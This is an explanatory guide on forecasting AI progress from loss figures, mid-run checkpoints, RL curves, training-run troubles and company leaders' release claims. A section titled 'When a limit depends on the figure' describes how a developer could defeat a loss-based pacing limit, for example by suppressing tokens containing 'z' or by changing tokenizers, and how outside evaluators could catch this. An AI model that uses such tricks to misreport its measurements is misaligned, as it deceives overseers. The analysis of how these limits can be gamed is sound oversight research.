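The idea fits what happened in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's scores rose quickly while its loss stayed flat. For 2026, it also requires that gains from longer answers slowed down as gains from pretraining sped up. That is possible, because a company must divide a limited number of researchers and chips between pretraining and RL, but it would be something of a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out almost exactly. The authors present their explanation only as a possibility, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

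There may also be no discrepancy yet. If the index had sped up from 14 to 20 points a year in February 2026, the best score in November would have been only 4.5 points above the old trend. That difference would be hard to detect because it is not much larger than the usual error in a single model's score. Post-training takes time, and OpenAI may still be learning how to get the most from its newer base models.

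An evaluator could test the METR note's explanation by limiting how much each model writes. If it is correct, scores for short answers should have risen faster in 2026, as loss fell faster, and the benefit of longer answers should have grown more slowly than before. Until someone runs this test, a sudden drop in a developer's loss is a reason to expect a somewhat better product, but not to assume that capability scores will rise seven times as fast.

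### When a limit depends on the figure

OpenAI published its losses to support Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The company therefore had an interest in presenting loss as an important measure. But publishing the figures also let competitors see how strong its base models were, and no limit was in force for it to avoid by giving false ones. The existing series is therefore fairly trustworthy as a record of what OpenAI measured.

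Later figures may deserve less trust. A company that wants to look strong has a reason to report a low loss, but one close to an agreed limit has a reason to report a high loss and may be able to do so without making its model noticeably worse.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Suppose one token in a thousand contains a "z", and a developer trains its model to give each such token a probability of about 2 in 10²². Each one then adds about 50 to the sum of the negative logs, so together they raise the average loss by about 0.05. A model whose loss would otherwise be 0.69 now has a loss of 0.74 and stays above a minimum of 0.70, although it can do nearly everything it could before.

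A company could also raise its reported loss in less conspicuous ways. A tokenizer that needs 8 per cent fewer tokens for the same text would raise a loss of 0.69 per token to 0.75. The company might also test the model on harder code, or report the loss from a checkpoint saved before mid-training. Some of these choices have innocent explanations, so an outsider who noticed one would find it hard to prove that the company meant to mislead.

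A developer can also obey the limit but defeat its purpose by putting its effort into RL instead. The reported loss is then accurate but less informative. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than none. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because a loss is at least a definite number.

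The usefulness of a loss figure depends a lot on who measures it. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's article discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. An evaluator with that access could choose the test text after the developer had finished pretraining, measure loss per byte, and look at the losses on individual tokens as well as the average. The missing "z" would be easy to find, because one token in a thousand would account for about 7 per cent of the total loss.

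## Judge a run that is still under way

Loss figures for finished base models appear late, if at all. While a run is under way, an outsider is more likely to have a single checkpoint score or a rumour that something has gone wrong. Interpreting either one requires knowing how the run would normally continue.

### Why a checkpoint understates the finished model

Loss falls steeply in the first few per cent of a run and then more and more slowly. In most runs it falls faster again near the end, because the developer lowers the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Each step uses only a small sample of the training data, so part of every adjustment is noise. A high rate speeds up early progress, but the noise keeps the parameters jumping around the best values. Lowering the rate reduces the loss by letting the parameters settle closer to those values.

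Developers plan these changes in a learning-rate schedule. They usually raise the rate from near zero over the first few thousand steps, because large early updates can destabilise the model. Some then lower it gradually for the rest of the run. Others hold it steady and lower it only in the last part, called the decay or cooldown.

Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, added this effect to the usual formula for loss:

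L = L₀ + A/S₁^α − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at every step so far, a rough measure of how far training has moved the parameters. S₂ measures how much the learning rate has come down. It is calculated from a running total that, at each step, shrinks by 0.1 per cent and then grows by the latest cut in the rate. S₂ is the sum of these running totals over all steps so far, which allows for the fact that loss keeps falling for a while after each cut. For a model with 594 million parameters, the fitted values were L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411.

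Suppose a developer trains that model for 20,000 steps, holding the learning rate at 0.0002 for the first 16,000 and then lowering it steadily to zero.

| Point in the run | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|
| Step 10,000 | 2.921 |
| Step 16,000, just before the cooldown | 2.854 |
| Step 20,000, after the cooldown | 2.778 |
| Step 20,000, if the rate had stayed at 0.0002 | 2.828 |

The last fifth of the run lowers the loss by 0.076, more than the 6,000 steps before it did. Without a cooldown, the model would need about 34,000 steps to reach the same final loss of 2.778. Extrapolating the curve from the first 16,000 steps gives a final loss of 2.828, which is 0.05 too high. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about that much.

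The logs of Marin, an open project that publishes its data, code and mistakes, show the same effect in a real run. At about 3.8 trillion tokens, the team began a cooldown of its 8-billion-parameter model, cutting the learning rate tenfold over the next trillion tokens. It then found it had time for more training and raised the rate again. The loss jumped, then settled only slightly below where it had been before the cooldown. Much of the cooldown's gain therefore seems to have come from the low rate itself. The team also changed the data both times, which may have affected the loss too.

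The team also evaluated an average of the model's recent parameters, which cancels out much of the noise from a high learning rate. On held-out web text, the averaged model's loss was consistently about 0.015 bits per byte lower than the ordinary checkpoint's. If a token covers four or five bytes, that is 0.04 to 0.05 nats per token, similar to the difference in the example above.

The end of a run also matters for test scores, because developers often save their best data for it. The Marin team ran the last sixth of its 32-billion-parameter model's training twice from the same checkpoint. Both runs used the same learning-rate schedule and 1.07 trillion tokens, but the second used different mathematics and code data and a better shuffling method.

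| Test | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| Average of 19 tests | 63.0 | 65.2 |

Part of the GSM8K difference is an artefact, because the first attempt accidentally trained on the test questions in another format, which made the model worse at the standard format. Still, nobody could have told from testing the shared checkpoint whether the finished model would score 29 or 43 on HumanEval.

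A score from the middle of a run is therefore usually an underestimate, and the gap is hard to predict for any single test. The gap is smaller if the developer cooled down a copy of the checkpoint before testing it. Marin did something similar early in its 8-billion-parameter run, briefly lowering the learning rate every 10,000 steps to check how the model was doing.

### Predicting the end from the middle

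A developer that knows its own schedule can predict the final loss quite well. Tissue and colleagues fitted their formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, then used it to predict the whole loss curve for runs of 60,000 steps with schedules that were not used in the fit. The average error was about 0.2 per cent, or roughly 0.005 in loss, a tenth of the error in the example above.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that the benefit of a lower learning rate builds up more slowly than Tissue's formula implies. They fit their own formula to two or three short runs and use it to predict longer ones. On models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, its average error was 0.004 to 0.005, compared with 0.005 to 0.007 for Tissue's. Repeating a run with a different random seed changes the loss by about 0.001, so there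 is little room for improvement. The formula also worked for a model with 1 billion parameters and for runs three times as long as those it was fitted to, but it was less accurate when the run was long or the peak learning rate was high. It also matched the published curve of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, but that test used the whole curve, so it supports the formula's shape and doesn't show how accurate its forecasts are.

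Simpler methods can work when the learning rate doesn't change. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) extrapolated the loss curve of a 2-billion-parameter model from 120 billion to about 200 billion tokens. The prediction was close for three of the four learning rates tested. At the fourth, which was too low for the model, the loss fell less steeply than predicted. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) describes a training method that needs no learning-rate schedule, and its loss curves are regular enough to predict from the part between 5 and 15 per cent of the run.

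A different approach uses small models as a template. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each loss curve like this:

Normalised loss = (loss now − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

L₀ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, as in the earlier formulas. When the researchers plotted normalised loss against the share of training completed, the curves for well-tuned models of different sizes overlapped almost exactly. Suppose the small models have a normalised loss of 1.2 at the halfway point. If a large model's loss is 2.10 halfway through and L₀ is 1.80, it is 0.30 above L₀. Dividing that gap by 1.2 gives a gap of 0.25 at the end of training, so the final loss should be about 2.05.

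Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with only 10 million to 80 million parameters, which predicted chess moves and small images. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves matched if every model had the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same schedule, and optimiser settings that averaged over the same share of the run. Using curves predicted from small models, the team could choose almost the best setting for a 3.3-billion-parameter model after 10 per cent of training, and for a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 30 per cent. Small models' curves can't be used this way if the developer changes the recipe between sizes. Meta's Llama 2 models, for example, don't share one curve because the amount of data per parameter varied with size.

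All these tests used runs that the researchers had set up or chosen for the purpose. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real runs from public logs and tested how well forecasting methods could predict the rest of each run from its first 20 per cent. A score of 0 meant a method did no better than assuming the curve would stay flat, and 1 meant a perfect forecast. On loss curves, the best general-purpose language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62, so their typical errors were a little over a third as large as those from assuming a flat curve. On a set of runs by community developers, whose logs were sparse and noisy, the best score was 0.31. Showing a model the full curves of three similar runs cut its errors on loss by 39 per cent.

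Some developers now make such forecasts in public. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the Marin team published a predicted loss of 2.252 before it started training a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. The run finished about a month later with a lower loss. Publishing the prediction before training lets outsiders judge the developer's forecasting as well as its model. The largest companies publish neither their predictions nor their loss curves, so outsiders can't apply any of these formulas to their runs.

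### The reinforcement learning stage

RL curves have a different shape. They usually show the pass rate, which is the share of problems the model solves, and this can't rise above 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C hours of computing, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is.

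An early lead can mislead, because the recipe that improves fastest may have a lower ceiling. In this invented example, both recipes start at 30 per cent with B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50 per cent and reaches half its gain after 5,000 hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 60 per cent and takes 10,000 hours to reach half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.7% | 35.0% |
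| 5,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| 90,000 | 48.9% | 57.0% |

Khatri and colleagues found that training on larger batches of problems, or letting the model write longer answers, slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling on performance.

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half. For the larger Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the run up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

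This is good evidence that a developer with a stable recipe can extrapolate by a factor of two or three, but weaker evidence about the finished model. The pass rates came from 1,000 held-out mathematics problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while this pass rate kept rising. Some of the other recipes became unstable at larger scale, which a smooth curve can't predict. The theoretical analysis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the fitted ceiling need not be the true limit of the training.

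Public RL runs are also much harder to forecast than Khatri's. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the best curve-fitting method scored only 0.13 on them, and the best language model 0.43. Those forecasts used a fifth of each run instead of half, and the runs came from more than twenty projects with different methods. So you can't infer much about where a model's RL scores will stop from a report that they are "still climbing", unless the developer has completed similar runs.

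### Which signs of trouble matter

The most visible sign of trouble is a loss spike, a sudden jump in loss that may or may not go away. In 2022 Meta and BigScience, an international research project, published logs of the runs behind OPT-175B and BLOOM, two of the largest open language models of the time. After a spike in the OPT-175B run, engineers paused, returned to a checkpoint from a few hundred steps earlier, skipped the data that seemed to have caused it and restarted, according to sungeuns in *Foundation Model Engineering*. Both models were still good enough to release. Large runs have since become steadier, and DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens without a rollback.

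Marin's 32-billion-parameter run shows how hard it is to judge loss spikes as they happen. The loss spiked repeatedly during the first 70,000 steps but recovered each time. Some outside observers told the team the run was "doomed", while others thought the curve looked acceptable. In a report written during the run, the Marin team took comfort that the model was well ahead of their smaller one at the same compute. The team tried limiting the size of updates and skipping suspicious ones, but neither stopped the spikes. By step 80,000, about 42 per cent of the way through, the run could no longer recover.

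The team then tried rebuilding the optimiser's records and switching to another optimiser, but both attempts failed. They fixed the problem by adding QK-Norm, a design change that keeps certain numbers in the model's attention layers from growing too large. They kept the existing parameters, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the run, and did not spike again. The pessimists had been right about the original design, but the finished model still beat OLMo 2 32B, the previous best fully open model, on 14 of 19 tests.

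Hardware failures usually delay a model more than they reduce its quality. The Marin 32B run began on chips that Google could take back at any time. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery from these interruptions as nearly automatic. The team later moved the run to an older type of chip, and training continued as before.

A restart can do hidden damage if it changes how the software does its arithmetic. Bergsma and colleagues were training a model with 1.8 billion parameters when the run resumed on a different allocation of chips, which triggered a numerical fault in the code that calculates the loss. The raw loss showed a clear problem only after 90 per cent of training, but comparing the run with the normalised curve of a smaller model showed that the trouble had begun at about 60 per cent. They fixed the code, went back to an earlier checkpoint and finished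 normally.

Data faults can be more serious, and the loss curve may not reveal them. The Marin team found the leaked GSM8K questions only because the model did unusually badly on that test. A second fault, in how the software shuffled the data, appeared near step 190,000 as a lasting shift in training loss, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. The team discarded the whole cooldown and repeated it, which took about a sixth as much computing as the rest of the project.

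A change of plan is, by itself, weak evidence that a run is in trouble. Marin's 8-billion-parameter run went through five unplanned phases, with different data, chips and batch sizes. After the third phase it scored 65.3 on MMLU, compared with 63.9 for Olmo 2 7B. The reason for the change matters more. A change made to use new data or more computing time is harmless, but a series of fixes for the same fault suggests that the developer hasn't found the cause.

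Even people with the full log often can't predict a failure. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones. Just before the failure, with 2 per cent of the budget to go, the best language models could pick the failing run out of a pair 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among monitors without access to the measure used to label the failures, the best caught 41 per cent of failures, with one false alarm for every five healthy runs. An anonymous report of a spike should therefore move a forecast only slightly. But public logs come mostly from projects that finished, so they probably make runs look more likely to recover from trouble than they are.

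### Llama 4 Behemoth

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and previewed a much larger model, Behemoth. Lockwood's *Llama 4* lists 2 trillion parameters for Behemoth, 288 billion of them active, and more than 30 trillion training tokens. These figures imply about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute.

In a post quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that Behemoth was "still training". He still said that it outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

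Six weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the model. Meta had moved its internal target from April to June and now expected "fall or later", according to Fortune's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* adds that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release. Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

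Meta never released Behemoth. In July 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence Leadership Compute Talent and Data* called it an "epic fail". By December Meta was working on a new model, codenamed Avocado, according to a CNBC report cited in Benzinga's *Meta Resets AI, Hardware Plans* (2025). Lockwood writes that Meta abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. It is still unclear whether pretraining finished.

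A careful reader in April could have accepted that the model existed, was very large and did well on some tests. The comparison deserved more caution, because Meta chose which "several" benchmarks to mention and nobody outside the company could test the model on the others.

Meta's choice of rivals also set a low bar, since GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Pro were not reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 had been on sale since December and was more than 5 points ahead of GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model could beat GPT-4.5 and still be well behind the frontier. Google had also released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro less than two weeks before Meta's announcement. Comparing Behemoth with other models that answer directly was reasonable, but customers would compare it with whatever was on sale when it came out. The industry trend rises 14 index points a year,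 so it would rise 7 points during a delay from April to October alone.

Training wasn't over, and a base model's loss is usually lower by the end of a run. But in his remarks on Behemoth, Al-Dahle didn't say how much of the run was left or whether the learning rate had already come down, so readers couldn't tell how much improvement to expect.

The same announcement also gives readers reason to be wary of how Meta chose its figures. Meta reported a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Meta later admitted that it had optimised its entries for the test, according to investingLive's *Meta delays rollout of flagship AI model amid internal performance concerns* (2025).

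Al-Dahle's claim may well have been true. But Behemoth used about 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick, so each token would have cost far more to produce. A narrow lead on a few tests might not have justified the expense, as some people inside Meta reportedly worried.

Behemoth's delay alone was weak evidence that the model would fail. GPT-5 also arrived later than people expected, but its score was almost exactly on the industry trend. The reported reason for Behemoth's delay was more worrying. More time can fix a shortage of chips or an unfinished safety test, but Meta's engineers had already spent extra time on the model without improving it enough.

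## Weigh what company leaders say

News of an unfinished model often comes from the head of the company training it, who can see internal test results but also wants to attract investors, staff and customers. A forecaster can learn more from a leader's remarks by separating the claims that can be checked from the rest, and by looking up how that leader's earlier claims turned out.

### What the speaker can know

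The examples below come from Elon Musk's statements about the Grok models of xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the speaker knows | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Grok 4.7 will arrive in three to four weeks | The plan and the work left, but not what will go wrong | The date passes without a release |
| Model size | Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters | The exact figure, once engineers settle the design | A technical report or company filing with a different figure |
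| Named score | Grok 4.6 scored 59 on an index of agent tasks | The exact figure, once somebody has run the test | The tester's own table, or a repeat of the test |
| Comparison with rivals | Grok 4.7 will "exceed all current models" | Scores for the latest checkpoint and for rivals' public models | Independent tests of both models after release |
| Impression | The next model will be "something special" | How the model seems to the people using it | Nothing |

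Claims about dates are the easiest to check, provided the speaker says exactly what will happen by then. In mid-September 2026 Musk said that Grok 4.8, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish training that week, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Eight weeks later he said it had entered reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). His September claim was too vague to tell whether pretraining overran or ended on time and the next stage started late.

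Size claims are usually reliable but not very useful. Musk told an investment conference on 14 November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In April 2026 he said that SpaceXAI was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5, so even if the November figure was true, it may not describe the product. A smaller model can also be stronger than a larger one. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* links Grok 4.5 to a base model called V9 with 1.5 trillion parameters. That is half the size Musk gave for Grok 3 and Grok 4, yet Grok 4.5 was the company's strongest model when it came out.

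It also helps to find out who first gave a figure. Three weeks after the conference, *Grok-5* (Buntz, 2025) listed the 6 trillion parameters among rumours and leaked specifications, but the number came from Musk.

The easiest claims to check are those that name a score, but the leader chooses which test to cite. On 20 August 2026, Musk shared another user's post on X that put Grok 4.6 level with Claude Opus 5, at 59, on an index of agent tasks run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) shows that he added only the model's name. On the same firm's main index, Grok 4.6 was 2 points behind Opus 5.

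Predicting how a new model will compare with rivals is harder, because a rival may release something better before the model is ready. Such predictions can also be hard to score if the speaker doesn't name a test.

Nobody can disprove an impression, and a single probability is almost as hard to disprove. In November 2025 Musk gave Grok 5 about a 10 per cent chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. If Grok 5 falls short, his estimate could still have been right. Only a long series of such forecasts would show whether events he gives a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten.

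Unflattering impressions deserve more attention, because a company head has little reason to invent them about his next product. In November 2026, for example, Musk said that Grok 4.8's scores were improving during RL but that its current state did not impress him.

### Musk's record on release dates

A record of a speaker's claims needs one line for each claim, with the date it was made, the deadline, the outcome and the slip (how long after the deadline the outcome came). If the speaker gives a range, the fairest deadline is the end of it. If the speaker later moves the deadline, the old line should stay and the new promise should get its own, because otherwise a model that is always three months away would never count as late.

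The original post or recording is the best source for a claim's wording, since a news report may leave out a word like "perhaps". The table lists some of Musk's main promises about new Grok models, most of which first appeared on X.

| Model | Date of claim | Promise | Deadline | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 1 July 2024 | August | 31 August 2024 | Released 13 August | None |
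| Grok 3 | 1 July 2024 | End of the year | 31 December 2024 | Released 17 February 2025 | 48 days |
| Grok 3.5 | Late April 2025 | Next week | Early May 2025 | Never released | – |
| Grok 4 | 27 June 2025 | Just after 4 July | About a week after 4 July | Released 9 July | None |
| Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of the year | 31 December 2025 | Unreleased on 7 December 2026 | 341 days so far |
| Grok 5 | Late 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | 31 March 2026 | Unreleased on 7 December 2026 | 251 days so far |
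| V9-Medium | 25 May 2026 | Two to three weeks | 15 June 2026 | Apparently released as Grok 4.5 on 8 July | 23 days |
| Grok 4.7 | About 12 August 2026 | Three to four weeks | About 9 September 2026 | Released 21 September | About 12 days |
| Grok 5 | 10 November 2026 | Perhaps two or three more months | 10 February 2027 | Open | – |

Musk met two of the eight deadlines that have passed. The list isn't complete, so that share is only a rough guide, but it fits his reputation. The Information wrote at the end of 2025 that he has "a long record of publicly setting aggressive deadlines" that his companies miss, including those for that year's AI models.

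Company leaders can underestimate how long a release will take, as Musk did with V9-Medium. On 25 May he announced that the model was trained and would come out in two to three weeks. In late June it was still in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, and he said RL was steadily improving it. So "trained" probably meant pretrained, with much of the post-training still to come. Grok 4.5 came out 44 days after the announcement, a little over twice the three weeks he had allowed at most.

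Some promises have deadlines but are too vague to include in a leader's track record. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk suggested that it might discover new technologies by the end of that year and "new physics" by the end of 2026, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. He also predicted that it would make playable games and watchable films by 2026. Nobody agreed what would count as a new technology or a watchable film.

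### Grok 5

In August 2025 Musk said he thought Grok 5 had "a shot at being true AGI" and that he had never felt that about anything before. He then expected to release it by the end of the year. By late 2025 the planned release had moved to the first quarter of 2026, and he was saying that Grok 5 would beat every other AI on every measure by a wide margin.

The first quarter passed without a release. On 4 August 2026 Musk told SpaceX's investors that the company planned to train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced in 25 years. When asked on 10 November whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, he said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, but thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in another two or three months. On 7 December Grok 5 was still unreleased, and several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing.

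When a deadline keeps moving, it helps to track how much time the speaker thinks is left. In August 2025 Musk thought Grok 5 was four or five months away. Fifteen months later he thought it was two or three months away, so his estimate of the remaining time had fallen by only about two months.

He attributes some of the delay to his engineers rewriting the software for training, RL and inference (running the finished model) in C and C++. The rewrite took about six to eight months, longer than he had first allowed for all of Grok 5. This is a better reason than the one reported for Meta's Behemoth, where engineers were struggling to improve the model itself. The new software should make later runs faster, but it isn't evidence that Grok 5 will be good.

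Forecasters can also use the record to adjust the latest promise. SpaceXAI took 44 days to release a model that Musk had said would take at most 21, and about 40 days for one he had said would take at most 28. If Grok 5 overruns in the same proportions, the promised three months would become about four to six, and the model would come out between late March and late May 2027. Two cases are weak evidence, and both involved smaller models. Since Grok 5 has already missed two deadlines by much more, the forecast should give substantial probability to a later date.

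### Grok 4.7 and "all current models"

In August 2026, the week Grok 4.6 came out, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" after more training on SpaceX data, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. He didn't say whether "current" meant the models on sale in August or those on sale when Grok 4.7 appeared, but the prediction was wrong either way.

A week before the launch, Musk said that Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Opus 5.0, not the newer Opus 5.1. Opus 5.0 was already on sale when he made the August prediction, so by his own account Grok 4.7 had only matched a model it was supposed to exceed.

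The scores in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) point the same way:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (programming) | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 (office work, rating) | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long tasks at a command line) | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
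| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (legal work) | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 came first on two of the seven tests, and Fable 5.1 was far ahead on Terminal-Bench. The company's main table also leaves out GPT-6 Astra, which had tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on Artificial Analysis's main index two weeks before the launch. By late October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on a new version of that index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

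Still, Grok 4.7 was a good model for its price. Fable 5.1 cost five times as much per input token and more than eight times as much per output token. If Musk had promised the best model at $2 per million input tokens, he might well have been right.

### Where Musk's claims held

Some of Musk's other comparisons were close to the truth. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) puts Grok 4.5 at 54 on the main index and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56, so "Opus-class" was a fair description, although Anthropic already had stronger models. Grok 4.5 was also cheaper, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8.

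A month later SpaceXAI had nearly caught up. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives Grok 4.6 a score of 61, in line with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 (62) and Claude Opus 5 (63). Artificial Analysis had ranked Grok 4 first when it came out the year before.

These claims described models that were finished or nearly finished. Musk called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class" when the company already had its test results, but he said Grok 4.7 would beat everything before its training was finished. His estimate a week before Grok 4.7's launch was much more modest and closer to the results. A forecaster can therefore give real weight to comparisons he makes close to release and very little to those he makes a month or more ahead.

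### Altman on GPT-5

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his promises about GPT-5 mostly in short public posts, and most of them held.

| Date of claim | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | OpenAI will not release anything called GPT-5 in 2024 | Held |
| 12 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 in weeks | Released after 15 days |
| 12 February 2025 | GPT-5 in months | Released on 7 August, nearly six months later |
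| 12 February 2025 | No separate release of o3 | Reversed on 4 April |
| 4 April 2025 | o3 in a couple of weeks | Released after 12 days |
| 4 April 2025 | GPT-5 in a few months | Released after four months |

Altman's record looks much better than Musk's, but Altman also set himself easier targets. "Months" could have covered almost any date in 2025. His clearest failure is the plan for o3, which he changed within eight weeks. Anyone who took his February post as a firm schedule would have expected OpenAI's next reasoning model to be GPT-5.

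Altman also said in April that OpenAI could make GPT-5 "much better than we originally thought". Nobody outside the company could check that, because OpenAI had never said how good it had expected GPT-5 to be. In July he told a podcast host that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he didn't fully understand, and that this had made him feel useless. That may well have happened, but one impressive answer is weak evidence of how well a model does on average.

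Altman had made a more testable claim in May 2024, that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. It was, but by no more than the industry trend implied for its release date. His enthusiasm was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but it added almost nothing to a forecast based on that trend.

He also sometimes lowered expectations. In July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he warned that GPT-5 was a different model and that the company would not release anything with that level of ability for many months. This was more useful than the podcast story because he named an ability that buyers should not expect.

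### Google DeepMind on AI's part in its progress

Two statements from one company can seem to conflict when they describe different quantities. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

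In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. If AI tools save researchers a lot of work but each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI would be a major factor and the index would still rise at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking about how often Google releases models. Artificial Analysis described Google as speeding up its releases in November, although Gemini 4 Neon was only slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon.

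The October account deserves more weight in a forecast of ability because it came with a measure, a trend and a figure for human involvement, and the company can repeat all three. The November remark is an informed opinion without a number. It would be more convincing if Google showed that its index had started to rise faster, or compared teams that used AI tools with teams that didn't.

### What leaders gain by talking a model up or down

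The most obvious reason for company leaders to sound optimistic is to raise money. OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round on 31 March 2025, four days before Altman said GPT-5 would be better than expected. When GPT-5 came out in August, the press was reporting talks about an employee share sale that would value the company at about $500 billion. Altman would have had a reason to sound confident whether or not the model was on track, though the timing doesn't show that he exaggerated.

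Hiring also gives leaders a reason to sound optimistic. Researchers want to work on the best models and often take part of their pay in shares, so a leader who admits that a run is going badly may lose the people needed to fix it. But staff can see internal results, so a leader who makes a wildly false public claim would lose some of their trust.

A leader may also have reasons to play a model down. Praise for the next model can hurt sales of the current one, since customers may wait. A cautious forecast is easier to beat. If a government is considering limits on powerful systems, a company may stress how much human work its models still need. It may instead stress the danger if it wants rules that would be harder for its rivals to meet.

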